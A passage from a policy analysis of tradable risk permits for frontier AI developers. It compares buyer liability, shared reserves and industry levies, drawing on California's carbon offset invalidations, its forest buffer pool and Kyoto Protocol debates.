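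Part of the difference is deliberate, since the policy excludes violations that caused or may cause serious harm. But Pfaff and colleagues also show why a firm might keep quiet about an expensive problem. If the policy waives the entire punitive part of a fine, reporting saves money only when that part's share of the fine is larger than the chance of escaping detection, regardless of the fine's size. For example, if the punitive part is 60% of the fine and the EPA would catch the firm 30% of the time, the firm would pay 40% of the fine by reporting and 30% on average by staying silent.

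An AI regulator with a policy like the EPA's might receive many reports of late paperwork and few of dangerous abilities. It should not copy the EPA's exclusion for serious harm, because it most needs reports of serious findings. It should also charge enough for unreported shortfalls that developers expect to lose more by staying silent than by reporting, which the EPA's discount alone can't ensure.

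Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that US regulators moved their enforcement effort away from firms that disclosed their own violations. This seems to have been reasonable on the whole, since firms that disclosed and committed to policing themselves went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. But an earlier version of the study found strong evidence of improvement only at facilities with clean past records. Frontier developers have short records, so regulators shouldn't test a developer much less because it has reported a few small mistakes.

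Outside testers are probably the best remedy for deliberate ignorance, because they can find dangers the developer chose not to look for. The regulator would have to pay them from a flat charge on all developers, so that A couldn't save money by ordering fewer tests. The testers would have to report directly to the regulator. Firms that buy A's spare permits might also want to inspect its model if they could lose by a revision. Outsiders still need A's cooperation to test the model without its safeguards or to see how customers use it. If A refused, the regulator could set the revised estimate at the top of the evaluators' range, which is 100 in a million in the example, until A gave them access. A would then need fewer permits if it cooperated, unless it expected them to find a risk at least that high.

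## When the buyers of permits pay

Under buyer liability, developer B would have to replace permits that developer A should never have sold, so B would have a reason to examine A's model before buying. In the example, the revised estimate for A's model is 60 in a million. A held only 50 permits in total, including the 30 it sold to B, so none of those 30 were spare. B has already surrendered them for its own model, but the regulator would count them toward A's model instead. B would then have to find 30 replacements, and A would owe the remaining 10.

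The regulator counts the 30 permits toward A's model to avoid collecting too many. If it cancelled them and also charged A for the whole shortfall of 40, it would collect 70.

The most useful record of buyer liability comes from California's carbon market, which applies it to offset credits. Each credit represents one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another gas, that a project outside the cap kept out of the air, for example by capturing methane from manure. Firms under the cap can use these credits to cover a small part of their emissions.

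### How California invalidates a credit

Section 95985 of the market's rules, in the text that Justia publishes, lets CARB invalidate credits it has already issued:

1. CARB decides provisionally that credits may be invalid. The project may have overstated its cuts by more than 5%, broken an environmental, health or safety law, or received credits for the same cuts under another programme. (A later update to the calculation method isn't a reason.)
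2. CARB immediately blocks transfers of every credit it issued for the same project report.
3. CARB notifies the firms that hold the credits, the firms that have used them and the project's operator. They have 25 days to respond, and CARB has 30 days to decide once it has all the information.
4. If CARB confirms its decision, it removes the invalid credits from the accounts of firms that still hold them.
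5. Firms that have already used invalid credits get six months to replace them with valid credits or other approved permits. After that, each missing credit is a separate violation.
6. If a firm that used the credits has gone out of business, the project's operator must replace them, also within six months.

When only some of a project's credits are invalid, every firm loses the same proportion:

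Credits a firm loses = credits it held or used × invalid credits ÷ credits issued

Suppose a project received 1,000 credits and CARB finds that it earned only 800. A refinery that used 300 of them has to replace 20%, or 60, so the regulator doesn't have to decide which credits were invalid. The same method would work for risk permits. If A's revised estimate were 35 instead of 60, only half of the 30 permits it sold would have been spare, so each buyer would replace half of the permits it bought from A.

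The 5% tolerance here is only a trigger, whereas California's under-reporting rule deducts 5% from what a firm owes. If a project receives 1,050 credits for cuts worth 1,000, they all stay valid, but if it receives 1,060, CARB invalidates all 60 excess credits. Washington State's rules have the same 5% trigger and a similar block on transfers.

Such a narrow trigger suits gases that a project can measure, but no evaluator can tell a risk of 20 in a million from one of 22. Under the credit scheme described earlier, a developer that declared a risk of 20 in a million had 30 credits to sell, and a revised estimate of 22 would invalidate two of them. A wider trigger would create a sudden jump in the number of permits owed. If nothing happened until the estimate for A's model had more than doubled, B would surrender no extra permits at a revised estimate of 40 but 21 at an estimate of 41. A deduction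 avoids this jump and the arguments it would cause among A, B and the regulator over a difference of one in a million.

California has also used the opposite rule. If CARB invalidates forest credits it issued up to 1 July 2014, the forest owner has to replace any that firms have already used.

### How long buyers stay at risk

CARB normally has eight years to invalidate a credit. A project can cut this to three years by bringing in a different verification firm. Depending on the type of project, the new firm either rechecks the same report or checks a later one. Checking a later report can shorten the period for up to three earlier reports.

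Amendments that took effect on 1 September 2026 (CARB, *California Cap on Greenhouse Gas Emissions and Market-Based Compliance Mechanisms Regulation*, 2026) tightened this rule. The look-back period now starts when CARB issues the credits. It used to start at the end of the period in which the project made the cuts, and CARB found that much of the look-back period could pass before the credits existed. Forest projects can delay verification for up to six years, which could leave as few as two of the eight years.

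The shorter period also now applies only after CARB has approved the second verification. Under CARB's *Final Regulation Order, Alternate/Accessible Format*, nobody from the first verification team can be on the second, so a new firm can't hire the old firm's verifiers to check their own work.

An AI scheme would need that last rule even more, since relatively few people can evaluate a frontier model and they may well move between the same few organisations. It would also need a much shorter look-back period. If B bought 30 permits from A every year and each could be challenged for eight years, B would eventually have 240 permits at risk, almost five years of the whole market's supply. A three-year period would reduce that to 90.

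The best part of California's design is that a second check releases buyers from liability early. The regulator could likewise free B from any later correction if a separate team of evaluators tested A's model within a few months of launch and confirmed the declared risk. A would have a reason to arrange the test, because permits that nobody can reopen should sell for more.

### The Clean Harbors case

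The first test of California's rule came in 2014, at an incinerator that Clean Harbors ran in El Dorado, Arkansas. Offset projects sent refrigerants and foam-blowing agents there to be destroyed, which earns credits because these gases warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does.

CARB put 4.4 million credits from the site under review on 29 May, after Clean Harbors settled a violation of federal environmental law, according to ICIS's *US* (2014). These were more than half of the credits CARB had issued by then, according to Carbon Pulse's *California clears livestock methane project in latest offset probe*. Trade in the site's credits stopped within days, according to Forest Trends' *Offset Invalidation Rules Tested In California Cap-and-Trade* (2014).

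The violation concerned a calcium chloride brine that the plant hadn't treated as hazardous waste (O'Brien and Kempf, 2014). It had nothing to do with how the plant destroyed refrigerants. In CARB's view, the violation began on 2 February 2012, when Clean Harbors received a federal inspection report about the brine, and ended the next day, when the plant changed how it handled the brine.

In October CARB proposed to invalidate 231,154 credits. Its final decision on 14 November covered 88,955, all from one project. CARB dropped a second project's credits from the list because they dated from outside the period of the violation, as Ecosystem Marketplace's *Despite Market Outcry, California Voids Some Carbon Offsets* (2014) reports. After five and a half months, CARB had invalidated about 2% of the credits under review.

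The supply of credits recovered quickly. CaliforniaCarbon.info's *Offset Scorecard* (2014) counts 1,067,290 new credits for projects that had used the plant, all issued on one day in late November. But Clean Harbors had already told ICIS that it would stop destroying gases for California's programme whatever CARB decided.

The inquiry's effect on the use of credits is harder to determine. Gonzalez (2015), in *Invalidation Risk Still Shadows California Offsets Market*, reports that firms could have used up to 11.6 million credits for their 2013 emissions by November 2014 but used only 1.7 million. She attributes this largely to the invalidation risk and a shortage of credits. The shortage alone might explain much of the low use, because CARB had issued only about eight million credits when the inquiry began.

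The firms that lost credits had bought them from a project developer. The developer had used an incinerator whose operator mishandled a brine. Checks on the credits would probably not have warned the buyers.

### The dairy cases

CARB's *Offset Credit Invalidation* lists six investigations since 2013. All of those after Clean Harbors concerned dairy farms that capture methane from manure. These are the five with a known result:

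| Project | Decided | What went wrong | Credits invalidated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Harbors, Arkansas | 2014 | Handling of hazardous waste | 88,955 |
| Bos Dairy, Indiana | 2016 | Alleged breaches of air permits | 0 |
| Scenic View Dairy, Michigan | 2020 | Too much manure on fields | 18,867 |
| Central Sands Dairy, Wisconsin | 2020 | Ammonia in groundwater | 4,896 |
| Central Sands Dairy, Wisconsin | 2023 | Ammonia in groundwater, late repairs | 13,040 |

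(The sixth, which CARB (2021) opened into Dairyland Farm in Wisconsin, was about a water permit.)

Scenic View shows how much can depend on the look-back period. According to CARB's *Final Determination* (2020) on the dairy, CARB learned on 23 April 2019 of a violation that spanned the project's first three reporting periods. A second verification had already shortened the look-back for each of them to three years. CARB could no longer invalidate the 36,687 credits from the first two reporting periods because their look-backs had expired, the second by less than three months. It invalidated most of the credits from the third on 30 January 2020, one day before their look-back expired. Firms had already used all of the invalidated credits, so they had to replace them.

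CARB had also frozen 15,697 credits from a fourth period because a Michigan agency told it that the violations had continued. A week later the agency said this was wrong. An AI regulator that froze permits because of one worrying test would presumably make similar mistakes, and might take more than a week to discover them.

At Central Sands, the project argued that no court had confirmed a violation and that the dairy had admitted nothing. The state had also closed its case. CARB's *Final Determination* (2020) on that dairy relied instead on four groundwater samples over the legal limit, and invalidated about a third of the credits for the period. Firms had already used some of the period's credits to meet their obligations. In the later case, CARB's *Final Determination* (2023) notes that all 13,040 credits were still in the agency's own account, so no buyer had to replace any.

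Gonzalez describes how, under the guidelines in force in 2015, a one-day violation could invalidate a whole reporting period's credits. For four of the six types of project, CARB now invalidates only the credits from the time of the violation. An AI scheme should do the same. If evaluators could show that A's safeguards failed for two months, B shouldn't have to replace permits for the whole year.

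### What California's record can tell an AI regulator

The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an American advocacy group, thinks buyer liability has worked well in California. EDF's *California’s experience with buyer liability shows how aviation can help ensure environmental* recommends it for the international scheme that offsets airlines' emissions. By EDF's count, CARB had invalidated 107,822 credits by 2020, or 0.3% of the 35 million it had issued under buyer liability. The true share is probably lower, because the 35 million seems to leave out later forest credits that the rule also covers. Firms could use offsets for up to 8% of their obligations, and used them for about 4.5% in 2013 and 2014 and 6.4% in the next three years. Prices stayed stable through the investigations.

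This is decent evidence that a carbon market can function with buyer liability. EDF also attributes the low number of invalid credits to buyers' checks, but the cases offer little support for that. CARB opened them after other agencies had found legal violations, not because buyers had caught or missed a bad project.

CARB doesn't seem to have used the 5% overstatement test in any of the six investigations, which is the more serious gap for AI. In each dairy case where it invalidated credits, it also concluded that the emission cuts were real, quantified and verified. Carbon Pulse reported that the violation at Clean Harbors was also unrelated to the credits themselves. The California cases therefore show what happens when buyers are held responsible for a supplier's permit violations, but not yet for a supplier's wrong estimate, which is the case that matters for A and B.

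### Guarantees and insurance

Buyers in California can pay someone else to take on the risk of invalidation. Some sellers offer "golden" credits, which come with a promise to replace any that CARB invalidates. Gonzalez reports that these sold for 12–13% more than credits under other contracts, although the sample was small.

That is a lot for such a rare event. If a replacement costs as much as a golden credit, a 12.5% premium makes sense for a buyer who puts the chance of invalidation at 11%. When Gonzalez was writing, CARB had invalidated 88,955 of about 19.5 million credits, less than 0.5%. Buyers may have expected worse to come, since most credits still had years of look-back ahead of them. They may also have been paying to avoid the trouble as much as the loss.

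Parhelion sold insurance that covered the cost of replacing invalid credits, and its chief executive said business had been very good since Clean Harbors. Some firms bought no offsets at all. JG Boswell, a farming company, said it wouldn't buy any until the risk was gone, because even golden credits weren't cheap enough compared with ordinary allowances.

The law makes the buyer liable to the regulator, but under a golden credit the buyer pays the seller to take that liability back by private contract. If B could get the same promise from A, a buyer-pays rule would change little unless A went bankrupt, in which case the regulator could still collect from B.

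Insurance would help B less than it helps a refinery. Parhelion's customers could spend their payout on other credits or allowances. In the example, A and B have surrendered every permit for the year, so B couldn't use a payout to buy the 30 it needs. An insurer could still be useful because it might be able to inspect A's model in confidence before setting a price, which A would be unlikely to let a competitor do.

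### The dispute over the Kyoto Protocol

Climate negotiators faced the same choice between buyer and seller liability under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emissions limits for industrialised countries and let them trade. A country that expected to stay below its limit could sell the difference, but it might sell too much and then exceed its limit. Seller liability would put that country in breach of the treaty, but no international authority was strong enough to make it cover the shortfall.

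Keohane and Raustiala, two scholars of international agreements, argue that buyer liability is essential where nobody can force the seller to comply, since the buyer's own government can usually force the buyer to. A buyer that might lose its permits will also pay less for permits from an unreliable country, which gives that country a reason to keep its promises. Zhang and other critics object that buyer liability works only by putting this kind of pressure on sellers, and that it hampers trade because a permit's value then depends on who sold it.

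Both sides agree on the mechanism, which only works if buyers can tell careful sellers from careless ones. Suppose a permit that nobody can reopen costs $1 million. A careful developer's permits have a 5% chance of proving invalid, and a careless developer's have a 35% chance. An informed buyer would pay $950,000 for the first kind and $650,000 for the second, so the careless developer would receive $300,000 less per permit.

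If buyers can't tell careful sellers from careless ones and expect equal numbers of each, they will offer each $800,000. A seller then loses no money by being careless. The careful developer gets $150,000 less than its permits are worth, so it may keep them, which leaves buyers with mostly careless sellers and pushes the price down further.

Timothy Cason ran a laboratory market for emissions permits in which buyers bore the loss if a seller's permits proved unreliable. Traders could invest in making their permits more reliable. In half the sessions nobody else could see whether they had invested, and in the other half they could invite an inspection that made it public. Allowing inspections significantly increased both investment in reliability and the market's efficiency. Uninspected permits usually sold at a substantial discount.

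This supports buyer liability only if buyers can get good information. The inspections in Cason's market were free and always accurate. Evaluations of frontier models cost money and can be wrong, and evaluators may still disagree by a large factor about the chance of a catastrophe.

The argument from weak enforcement is also much less persuasive within one country. A national AI regulator can fine A, freeze its account or order it to switch off its model, but an international body could do none of these things to a government. The argument would become persuasive again if permits were traded across borders. If an American developer bought permits from a foreign developer whose government refused to correct a bad estimate, American regulators could act only against the buyer.

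### Whether B could judge A's model

In a permit market for frontier AI, the most likely buyers are other frontier developers. They can judge a model better than most buyers of carbon credits can judge a dairy, because their staff know how such models fail and can test the seller's public model as any customer can.

But public access leaves out much of what determines the estimate. No rival could have found the gap in Anthropic's biological weapons filters by using the public product. A would also have good reasons to refuse B further access. Its test results and safeguards are trade secrets, and a detailed account of how to get past the safeguards would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Competition authorities might also object to two of the few frontier developers sharing such information.

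Land trusts in California have made a similar complaint. They own limited rights over some forests in the offset programme, and can be liable if the landowner cuts down trees that earned credits. In comments collected in CARB's *Appendix 5*, the critics said this discourages projects by making third parties liable for things they can't control and typically don't know about. CARB left the rule alone, partly because it had proposed no change to it, and said the parties should settle the matter by contract. That answer is reasonable where a land trust can negotiate before it takes on the rights, but weaker for B, which may have nobody else to buy from.

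Even good information might not reach the regulator. Before the sale, B gains from finding problems in A's model because they lower the price, but after buying the permits, B gains if nobody finds them. If B discovered in March that A's safeguards were easy to get past, it could lose 30 permits by reporting it. Under seller liability, B would lose no permits and might be glad to report a competitor. So a rule meant to make buyers inspect models could discourage some of the people best able to spot a dangerous one from reporting it.

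The rule would also give A an incentive to understate its risk, because A could profit and harm a competitor by doing so. Suppose A declares 20, sells 30 permits to B and later reports that the risk is 50. The 30 permits that B used now count toward A's model, so A owes nothing more and keeps the money from the sale. B has to find 30 more permits or switch off its model.

This removes A's reason to avoid testing after launch, at least for increases up to 50, because B would pay for them. But it rewards A for understating its risk in its original declaration. The only restraint is the price B was willing to pay, which B had to decide before A's true risk was known. A regulator could also punish A if it could prove that A had lied.

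### Trade among a handful of firms

A refinery that worries about invalid credits can spread its purchases over several offset projects, but B might have only one or two possible sellers. With five developers in the market, buyer liability could split one kind of permit into five, each with its own price and perhaps only one seller. Some developers would probably keep spare permits they would otherwise have sold, and the market would lose much of its advantage over fixed limits for each firm.

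A freeze on transfers would also do more harm. CARB's inquiry into a single incinerator froze more than half of California's credits. In the example, A's sales account for 30 of the market's 50 permits, so one inquiry into A would affect 60% of them. If B hadn't yet surrendered its permits and the inquiry took as long as the Clean Harbors inquiry, B could be without cover for almost half the permit year. The regulator could avoid this by letting B surrender the permits provisionally while blocking any further sales.

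B's possible loss is also much larger than the price of the permits. Suppose B pays $30 million for 30 permits and its model earns $3 billion a year. If B has a 1% chance of losing the permits and having to switch off its model for six months, its expected loss is $15 million. B would therefore pay up to 50% more for permits it could not lose. If A's permits were the only ones for sale, B might have to accept the risk anyway, and buyer liability would then raise B's costs without putting any pressure on A.

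Another problem is that the wrong model may be
 shut down. B would have to make its model safer or withdraw it while A's riskier one kept running, even though B's estimate of 30 in a million hasn't changed. In a busy market this might not matter much, because B could buy permits from whichever developer valued them least. But with only two firms and no spare permits, B could easily have to shut down its model.

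For AI, it seems better to make buyers liable only in three narrower cases. The first is a buyer that knew the declared risk was wrong when it bought. The second is a buyer under the same ownership as the seller. Otherwise, A could declare a low risk, sell its spare permits cheaply to a sister company and go bankrupt before the revision, and the sister company could keep using them. The third is a buyer of permits from a country that won't enforce corrections. These buyers either have better information than B or can avoid sellers beyond the regulator's reach.

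## When a common reserve pays

If the firms that buy permits are mostly safe from later corrections, the regulator needs another source for developer A's 40 missing permits. It could keep a common reserve, a pool of permits set aside in advance to cover shortfalls. An error in A's estimate then wouldn't have to shut down developer B's model. But other developers would help pay for the reserve, and it would work much better for errors that come one at a time than for a discovery that raises the estimated risk of every model at once.

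### Filling and refilling a reserve

Suppose the regulator sets aside a tenth of the cap each year. In the example, A would receive 45 permits instead of 50. After surrendering 20, it would have 25 left to sell to B, which needs 30. B would have to make its model safer or switch it off for two months, before anybody had found a mistake. When evaluators revised A's estimate, the five permits in the reserve would cover an eighth of the 40-permit shortfall. Saving all 40 would take eight years if none were used, and permits saved from earlier years can offset A's extra risk only if the cap applies to several years together.

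The regulator could instead create the reserve's permits on top of the cap. This would cost developers nothing, but every permit the regulator used would take the total risk above the cap, and the public would bear the extra risk.

After the reserve is used to cover A's shortfall, the regulator has to refill it. The regulator can set aside more of every developer's permits, which makes careful developers cover other developers' mistakes, or it can make A replace the permits that were used. If A has to replace them, the reserve in effect lends A the permits, so the regulator receives them on time but A still owes them.

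### California's forest buffer

California's carbon market has run a reserve for forests for more than a decade. Forest owners earn offset credits for the carbon in their trees, and the programme promises that the carbon will stay there for 100 years. To back this promise, each project puts part of its credits into the Forest Buffer Account. If a fire, drought or disease releases carbon that has already earned credits, the California Air Resources Board retires the same number of credits from the account, so firms that bought the project's credits lose nothing.

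By January 2022, projects had contributed 31 million credits to the buffer pool, or 13.4% of all credits issued, according to *California Forest Carbon Buffer Pool is Not Enough*. A typical project contributed only about 2–4% of its credits to cover wildfire. The rest of its contribution was meant to cover disease and insects, drought, and financial and management risks.

California's buffer pool for forest carbon offsets set aside far too little for fire. *California's forest carbon offsets buffer pool is severely undercapitalized* (Badgley et al., 2022) reports that in less than ten years, wildfires used up at least 95% of what projects had contributed to cover a century of fires. It also estimates that a single tree disease, sudden oak death, could use up everything set aside for disease and insects. By November 2023, CarbonPlan (2023), a nonprofit that tracks the programme, had counted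 nearly 11 million credits of wildfire losses against about 6.6 million set aside for fire. About half of the losses came from one project, Colville, in Washington State.

This doesn't mean the buffer is about to run out. CARB can use credits contributed for one risk to cover another, as CarbonPlan (2022) points out. On 2 July 2026 the buffer held 27.9 million credits, according to CARB's *Linked California and Québec Cap-and-Invest Programs Compliance Instrument Report* (2026). That was about 12% of all forest credits.

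But the balance is a poor guide to whether the buffer is large enough. New projects contribute credits now for fires that may come decades later, so the balance can stay steady while the programme grows, even if contributions are too small. Losses can also take years to be deducted. CarbonPlan (2025) found that five years after the Lionshead Fire burned one of the forests, nobody had published the size of the loss or taken credits out of the buffer for it. CARB and the project's registry had said earlier that the project reported the loss properly but that technical reasons kept the information from becoming public. When losses are deducted, they can be large. The buffer shrank by more than 3.4 million credits in one quarter, according to CarbonPlan (2024).

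Badgley (2026) reports in *The 2026 fire season has officially begun for California forest offset projects* that a lightning storm during a drought started large fires in two projects in July 2026. One fire burned more than half of the Opal Mountain project in Oregon, which will probably end the project and take over 500,000 credits from the buffer, about 2% of its balance. The other burned through Colville again, and Badgley expects that loss to be at least as large.

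*Forest carbon protocols underestimate climate-driven carbon loss risks*, a study published in *Nature* in June 2026, estimates that the buffer of the largest forest carbon programme in the contiguous United States, evidently California's, is too small by a factor of about 6.3 (plausible range 2.2 to 8). At the central estimate, the July balance would have to grow to about 176 million credits, more than three quarters of all the forest credits that exist, which would leave projects very little to sell. The Nature Conservancy, an environmental group, is less pessimistic about the same results because many forests grow back and programmes can strengthen their buffers.

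### CARB's answer to its critics

Forest companies and other critics objected to how CARB's 2026 rules count losses. When a project estimates how much carbon a fire released, it must use methods that are more likely to overstate the carbon still in the forest. CARB says this stops statistical noise from draining the buffer. The critics reply that overstating the remaining carbon understates the loss, and a coalition of Californian forest owners and tribes called the difference "unrecognized atmospheric harm". CARB kept the rule but agreed to discuss it further.

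The critics also say that the rules make it nearly impossible to claim for slow losses. An insect pest can kill trees over 10 or 20 years, and an owner would have to work out how many died in each reporting period, when a single forest inventory can cost more than $100,000. CARB answered that its rules already required annual monitoring, and that if too much time passes, a verifier may be unable to tell what killed the trees. This is a fair point, but the buffer probably still covers sudden losses better than slow ones. An AI reserve could have the same weakness if a model became more dangerous gradually as customers connected it to new tools.

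Critics also doubt the science behind the contributions. Mason (2026), of the conservation group Pacific Forest Trust, says the programme's technical rules have not had a scientific update in a decade, and that fires, drought and pests are using up the buffer faster than its designers intended. CARB must report to the state legislature on the offset programme by 31 December 2026 and update those rules by January 2029.

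CARB's rule on counting losses shows a conflict of interest that an AI regulator should avoid. Whoever manages a reserve has a reason to count losses low. If the AI reserve had 30 permits left, its manager would much prefer a revised estimate of 50 in a million for A's model to one of 60, because the reserve could cover it in full. It would be better if the people who decide on revised estimates didn't also manage the reserve.

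### Quebec's reserve and Kyoto's

Quebec, whose carbon market is linked to California's, keeps an Environmental Integrity Account to replace faulty offset credits. California mostly requires the firms that bought such credits to replace them. In July 2026, Quebec's account held only 64,039 offset credits, about 2.8% of all those from Quebec's projects.

CARB has invalidated about 126,000 of the roughly 61 million credits it has issued outside forests, or 0.2%, so a 2.8% reserve could have replaced them 13 times over. This is a good argument for using a small reserve instead of making buyers liable where mistakes are rare and unconnected. But CARB invalidated those credits because projects had broken environmental rules, so its record is weak evidence that a small reserve could cover errors in risk estimates, which are probably more common and can be much larger.

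Under the Kyoto Protocol, each country that sold emissions permits had to keep a reserve of its own. This "commitment period reserve" was either 90% of the permits the country started with or five times its latest reviewed annual emissions, whichever was lower. (The permits covered a five-year period.)

This rule wouldn't have prevented developer A's shortfall. Ninety percent of A's original 50 permits is 45, but its latest official figure was its declared risk of 20. A would have had to keep only the lower number, so it could still have sold the other 30 permits. Kyoto's rule stops sellers from selling permits they already know they need, but it depends on the same estimate that may later prove wrong. A flat 90% rule would have cut A's shortfall from 40 to 15, but A could have sold only five permits, which would leave very little of the market.

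### Levies on the whole industry

Collecting permits from the other developers after a shortfall would avoid keeping permits idle. US nuclear law takes this approach with money. If an accident costs more than a reactor operator's own insurance covers, every reactor operator has to contribute, up to a legal limit.

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if one frontier AI company caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the others would cover the rest. Riskier companies would pay more, under a formula that could include their computing power, the size of their models and their revenue from AI. Friedman bases the proposal on the FDIC, the agency that insures American bank deposits and charges banks partly according to their risk.

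If one of ten developers is short by 40 permits, a levy would require each of the other nine to surrender about 4.4. They can do this only if they have permits to spare. Companies usually still have some money after an accident, but in the example A and B have already surrendered every permit for the year, so a levy would have to come out of next year's permits.

Friedman expects shared liability to make companies watch each other, since each would lose if another were careless. The nuclear industry offers some support for this. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes how members of an insurance company owned by the nuclear utilities must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects plants and spreads good practice. After one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute raised them with the utility's board and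 the nuclear regulator, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

The effect would probably be weaker for permits. Friedman's levy applies after a catastrophe, which no company could hide, while a permit levy would apply after a revised risk estimate. Before A launches its model, B would want A to test it carefully. After launch, B would have a reason to keep quiet about a flaw, as it would under buyer liability, but the reason would be weaker because all the developers would share the loss.

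### How large a reserve would have to be

Suppose ten developers each run one model with a declared risk of 20 in a million, and each model has a 10% chance of being revised to 60 during the year. A revised model is short by 40 permits, so the expected shortfall for all ten is 10 × 10% × 40 = 40 permits. Whether the revisions are connected doesn't affect this average, but it does affect how large a reserve the market needs.

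If the revisions are independent, a year with four or more of them is unlikely. The chance of exactly n revisions is

P(n) = C(10, n) × 0.1ⁿ × 0.9¹⁰⁻ⁿ

where C(10, n) is the number of ways to choose n models out of ten. Adding up the chances of zero, one, two and three revisions gives 98.7%, so a reserve of 120 permits is enough in about 99 years out of 100. If a single finding moves all ten models together, there is a 90% chance that nobody needs the reserve and a 10% chance that the developers need 400 permits.

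The truth is probably in between. The middle column below assumes a 5% chance of a finding that causes a revision for all ten models. Without such a finding, each model has a separate revision chance of about 5.3%, which keeps its overall chance at 10%.

| Permits in the reserve | Enough if revisions are independent | Enough if half the risk is shared | Enough if all the risk is shared |
|---|---|---|---|
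| 40 | 74% | 86% | 90% |
| 80 | 93% | 94% | 90% |
| 120 | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 400 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When risk is shared, increasing the reserve from 80 permits to 120 hardly helps. If the chance of a finding that affects all ten models is above 1%, a regulator that wants to be 99% sure of covering every shortfall needs the full 400 permits, twice the number the developers need for their declared risks.

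Even a reserve of 120 permits would be a large burden, because each developer would have to put in 12 permits on top of the 20 for its own model, then about four a year to replace average losses. The reserve would still tie up far fewer permits than having each developer keep 40 spares of its own, which would take 400. Sharing helps more in a larger market. For the same 99% confidence, if revisions are independent, five models need 16 permits each, ten need 12 and a hundred need about seven. Frontier AI has few developers, so the number of permits needed per model would be near the top of that range.

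These figures also assume that the regulator knows the chance is 10%, and it could be wrong. The designers of California's buffer had fire records to work from and still set aside far too little for wildfire. Nobody has a comparable record of revisions to AI risk estimates.

### Why one finding can move many estimates

AI developers build similar systems, so an attack on one may work on others. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, gives the example of a jailbreak that researchers discover at one lab and that works on similar systems elsewhere, before any lab has finished its own review. If ten developers all assumed that their safeguards stop 95% of dangerous attempts, one such discovery could prove all ten wrong.

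Evaluators also share methods, so if they all revise the same assumption, such as how many people would try to make a biological weapon, the estimates for every capable model move together. Similarly, adding climate change to the projections in the 2026 forest study raised the share of the contiguous United States likely to lose forest carbon to wildfire within a century from 10% to 33%, according to UC Santa Barbara. The shares for drought and insects each rose by only two percentage points.

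Not every revision would be shared. The gap in Anthropic's biological weapons filters was one company's mistake, and OpenAI's Sol and Astra differed a lot in how well they resisted the same jailbreaks. There isn't enough evidence to say what proportion of the risk is shared, but it would be reckless to assume that the shared risk is below 1% a year.

Mehta proposes copying Basel III, the international banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Labs would have to meet larger "buffers" when AI capabilities were advancing quickly, and could reduce them when progress slowed. These buffers are extra testing, audits and limits on how fast labs deploy models, not permits, and Mehta designed them for models that labs use internally. But the timing would also suit a permit reserve. Large revisions seem most likely during rapid progress, and the regulator has to collect permits before they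 happen, because afterwards nobody will have any to spare.

### When every developer is short

If one finding raises all ten risk estimates, every developer needs more permits and none has any to sell, so trading can't fix the shortage. The regulator could divide a reserve of 120 permits equally, but each developer would get only 12 of the 40 it needs. If the regulator auctioned the permits instead, they would cover three models in full and leave the other seven with nothing.

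Withdrawing models helps most because it reduces the number of permits developers need. If the finding comes at mid-year and shows that the estimates were wrong from the start, the developers together owe ten times as many permits as A did in the earlier example: 400 if all ten models keep running, 250 if new safeguards immediately halve the risk, and 100 if all ten models are withdrawn. A reserve of 120 would be enough only if the developers withdrew all ten, and customers would then lose all of them at once.

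Giving developers more time works if the shortage is temporary. California's fuel standard lets firms spread a debt over five years with interest. On the same terms, ten developers that together owed 400 permits would surrender about 92 a year. If the cap was 200 permits a year, the remaining 108 would be enough to run only one of the ten models for the whole year, at 60 permits per model.

The regulator could also offset the extra permits gradually by taking them out of future caps, as California did after Ontario left the shared carbon market in 2018. Ontario's departure left about 13.2 million more allowances in Californian and Quebec accounts than those two governments had issued. California retired 11.3 million of its own allowances, about 1.13 million from each year's supply between 2021 and 2030, rather than cancel allowances that firms had bought in good faith. Quebec retired the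 other 1.8 million from its 2017 supply.

This is a good precedent for protecting buyers, but California's debt was tiny in comparison. Its contribution took less than half a percent of the two governments' combined supply in each of the later years. Spreading 400 risk permits over ten years would take 40 a year, a fifth of the 200-permit cap. The remaining 160 would cover two models at 60 permits each, while the full cap would cover only three.

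Extra time and future caps can settle the debt for the past, but they can't keep all ten models running unchanged, so the developers also have to reduce the risk from then on. If new safeguards halved each model's risk to 30, the cap would cover six models, or five while the developers paid off the 250 permits they owed over ten years. If the government instead raised the cap to 600 so that every model could stay, it would accept three times the risk it originally thought tolerable. There might be a case for this if the models were extremely valuable, but the government should make that case openly, not present the change as a technical correction.

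Bluemel's *Unraveling the Global Warming Regime Complex* proposes a fund that would let countries about to miss their Kyoto emissions targets comply at the last minute by paying for cuts elsewhere. AI developers short of permits could likewise pay for protections outside their own models, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. But the regulator would have to estimate how much risk each payment removed, and that estimate could be wrong too. It would also have to avoid counting the benefit twice, since better screening might already lower the revised risk estimates for the models.

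### Keeping developers careful

A reserve that covers shortfalls for free gives A a reason to declare too little, which economists call moral hazard. In the earlier declaration formula, it reduces the multiple A owes on a shortfall to zero. A would then declare the lowest figure its evaluator would approve, sell its spare permits and rely on the reserve to cover any revision.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists the tools insurers use against moral hazard. They can make customers pay part of each loss, charge riskier customers more, inspect them, or refuse to pay out after gross negligence. The first tool would be too weak for permits, because a developer gains by understating its risk even if it later has to replace every missing permit one for one. Having to replace only half of them wouldn't stop A from doing so.

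Refusing to cover shortfalls caused by carelessness is more promising. California's forest buffer doesn't cover fires caused by negligence, or carbon that an owner loses on purpose. An AI reserve could exclude a shortfall that an ordinary test would have revealed. This would need a fair way to decide what counts as an ordinary test, which could easily lead to long disputes because the field changes so quickly.

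Raising a developer's contribution after an error is simpler. Suppose A's annual contribution rises by a quarter of its past shortfall for eight years. After a shortfall of 40, A contributes an extra ten permits a year, or 80 in total. This has the same effect as taking twice the shortfall at once, which is enough to get A to declare the middle of its range if a re-estimate is certain, but it gives A time to find the permits. The method works less well on a developer that expects to leave the market or go bankrupt before the eight years are up.

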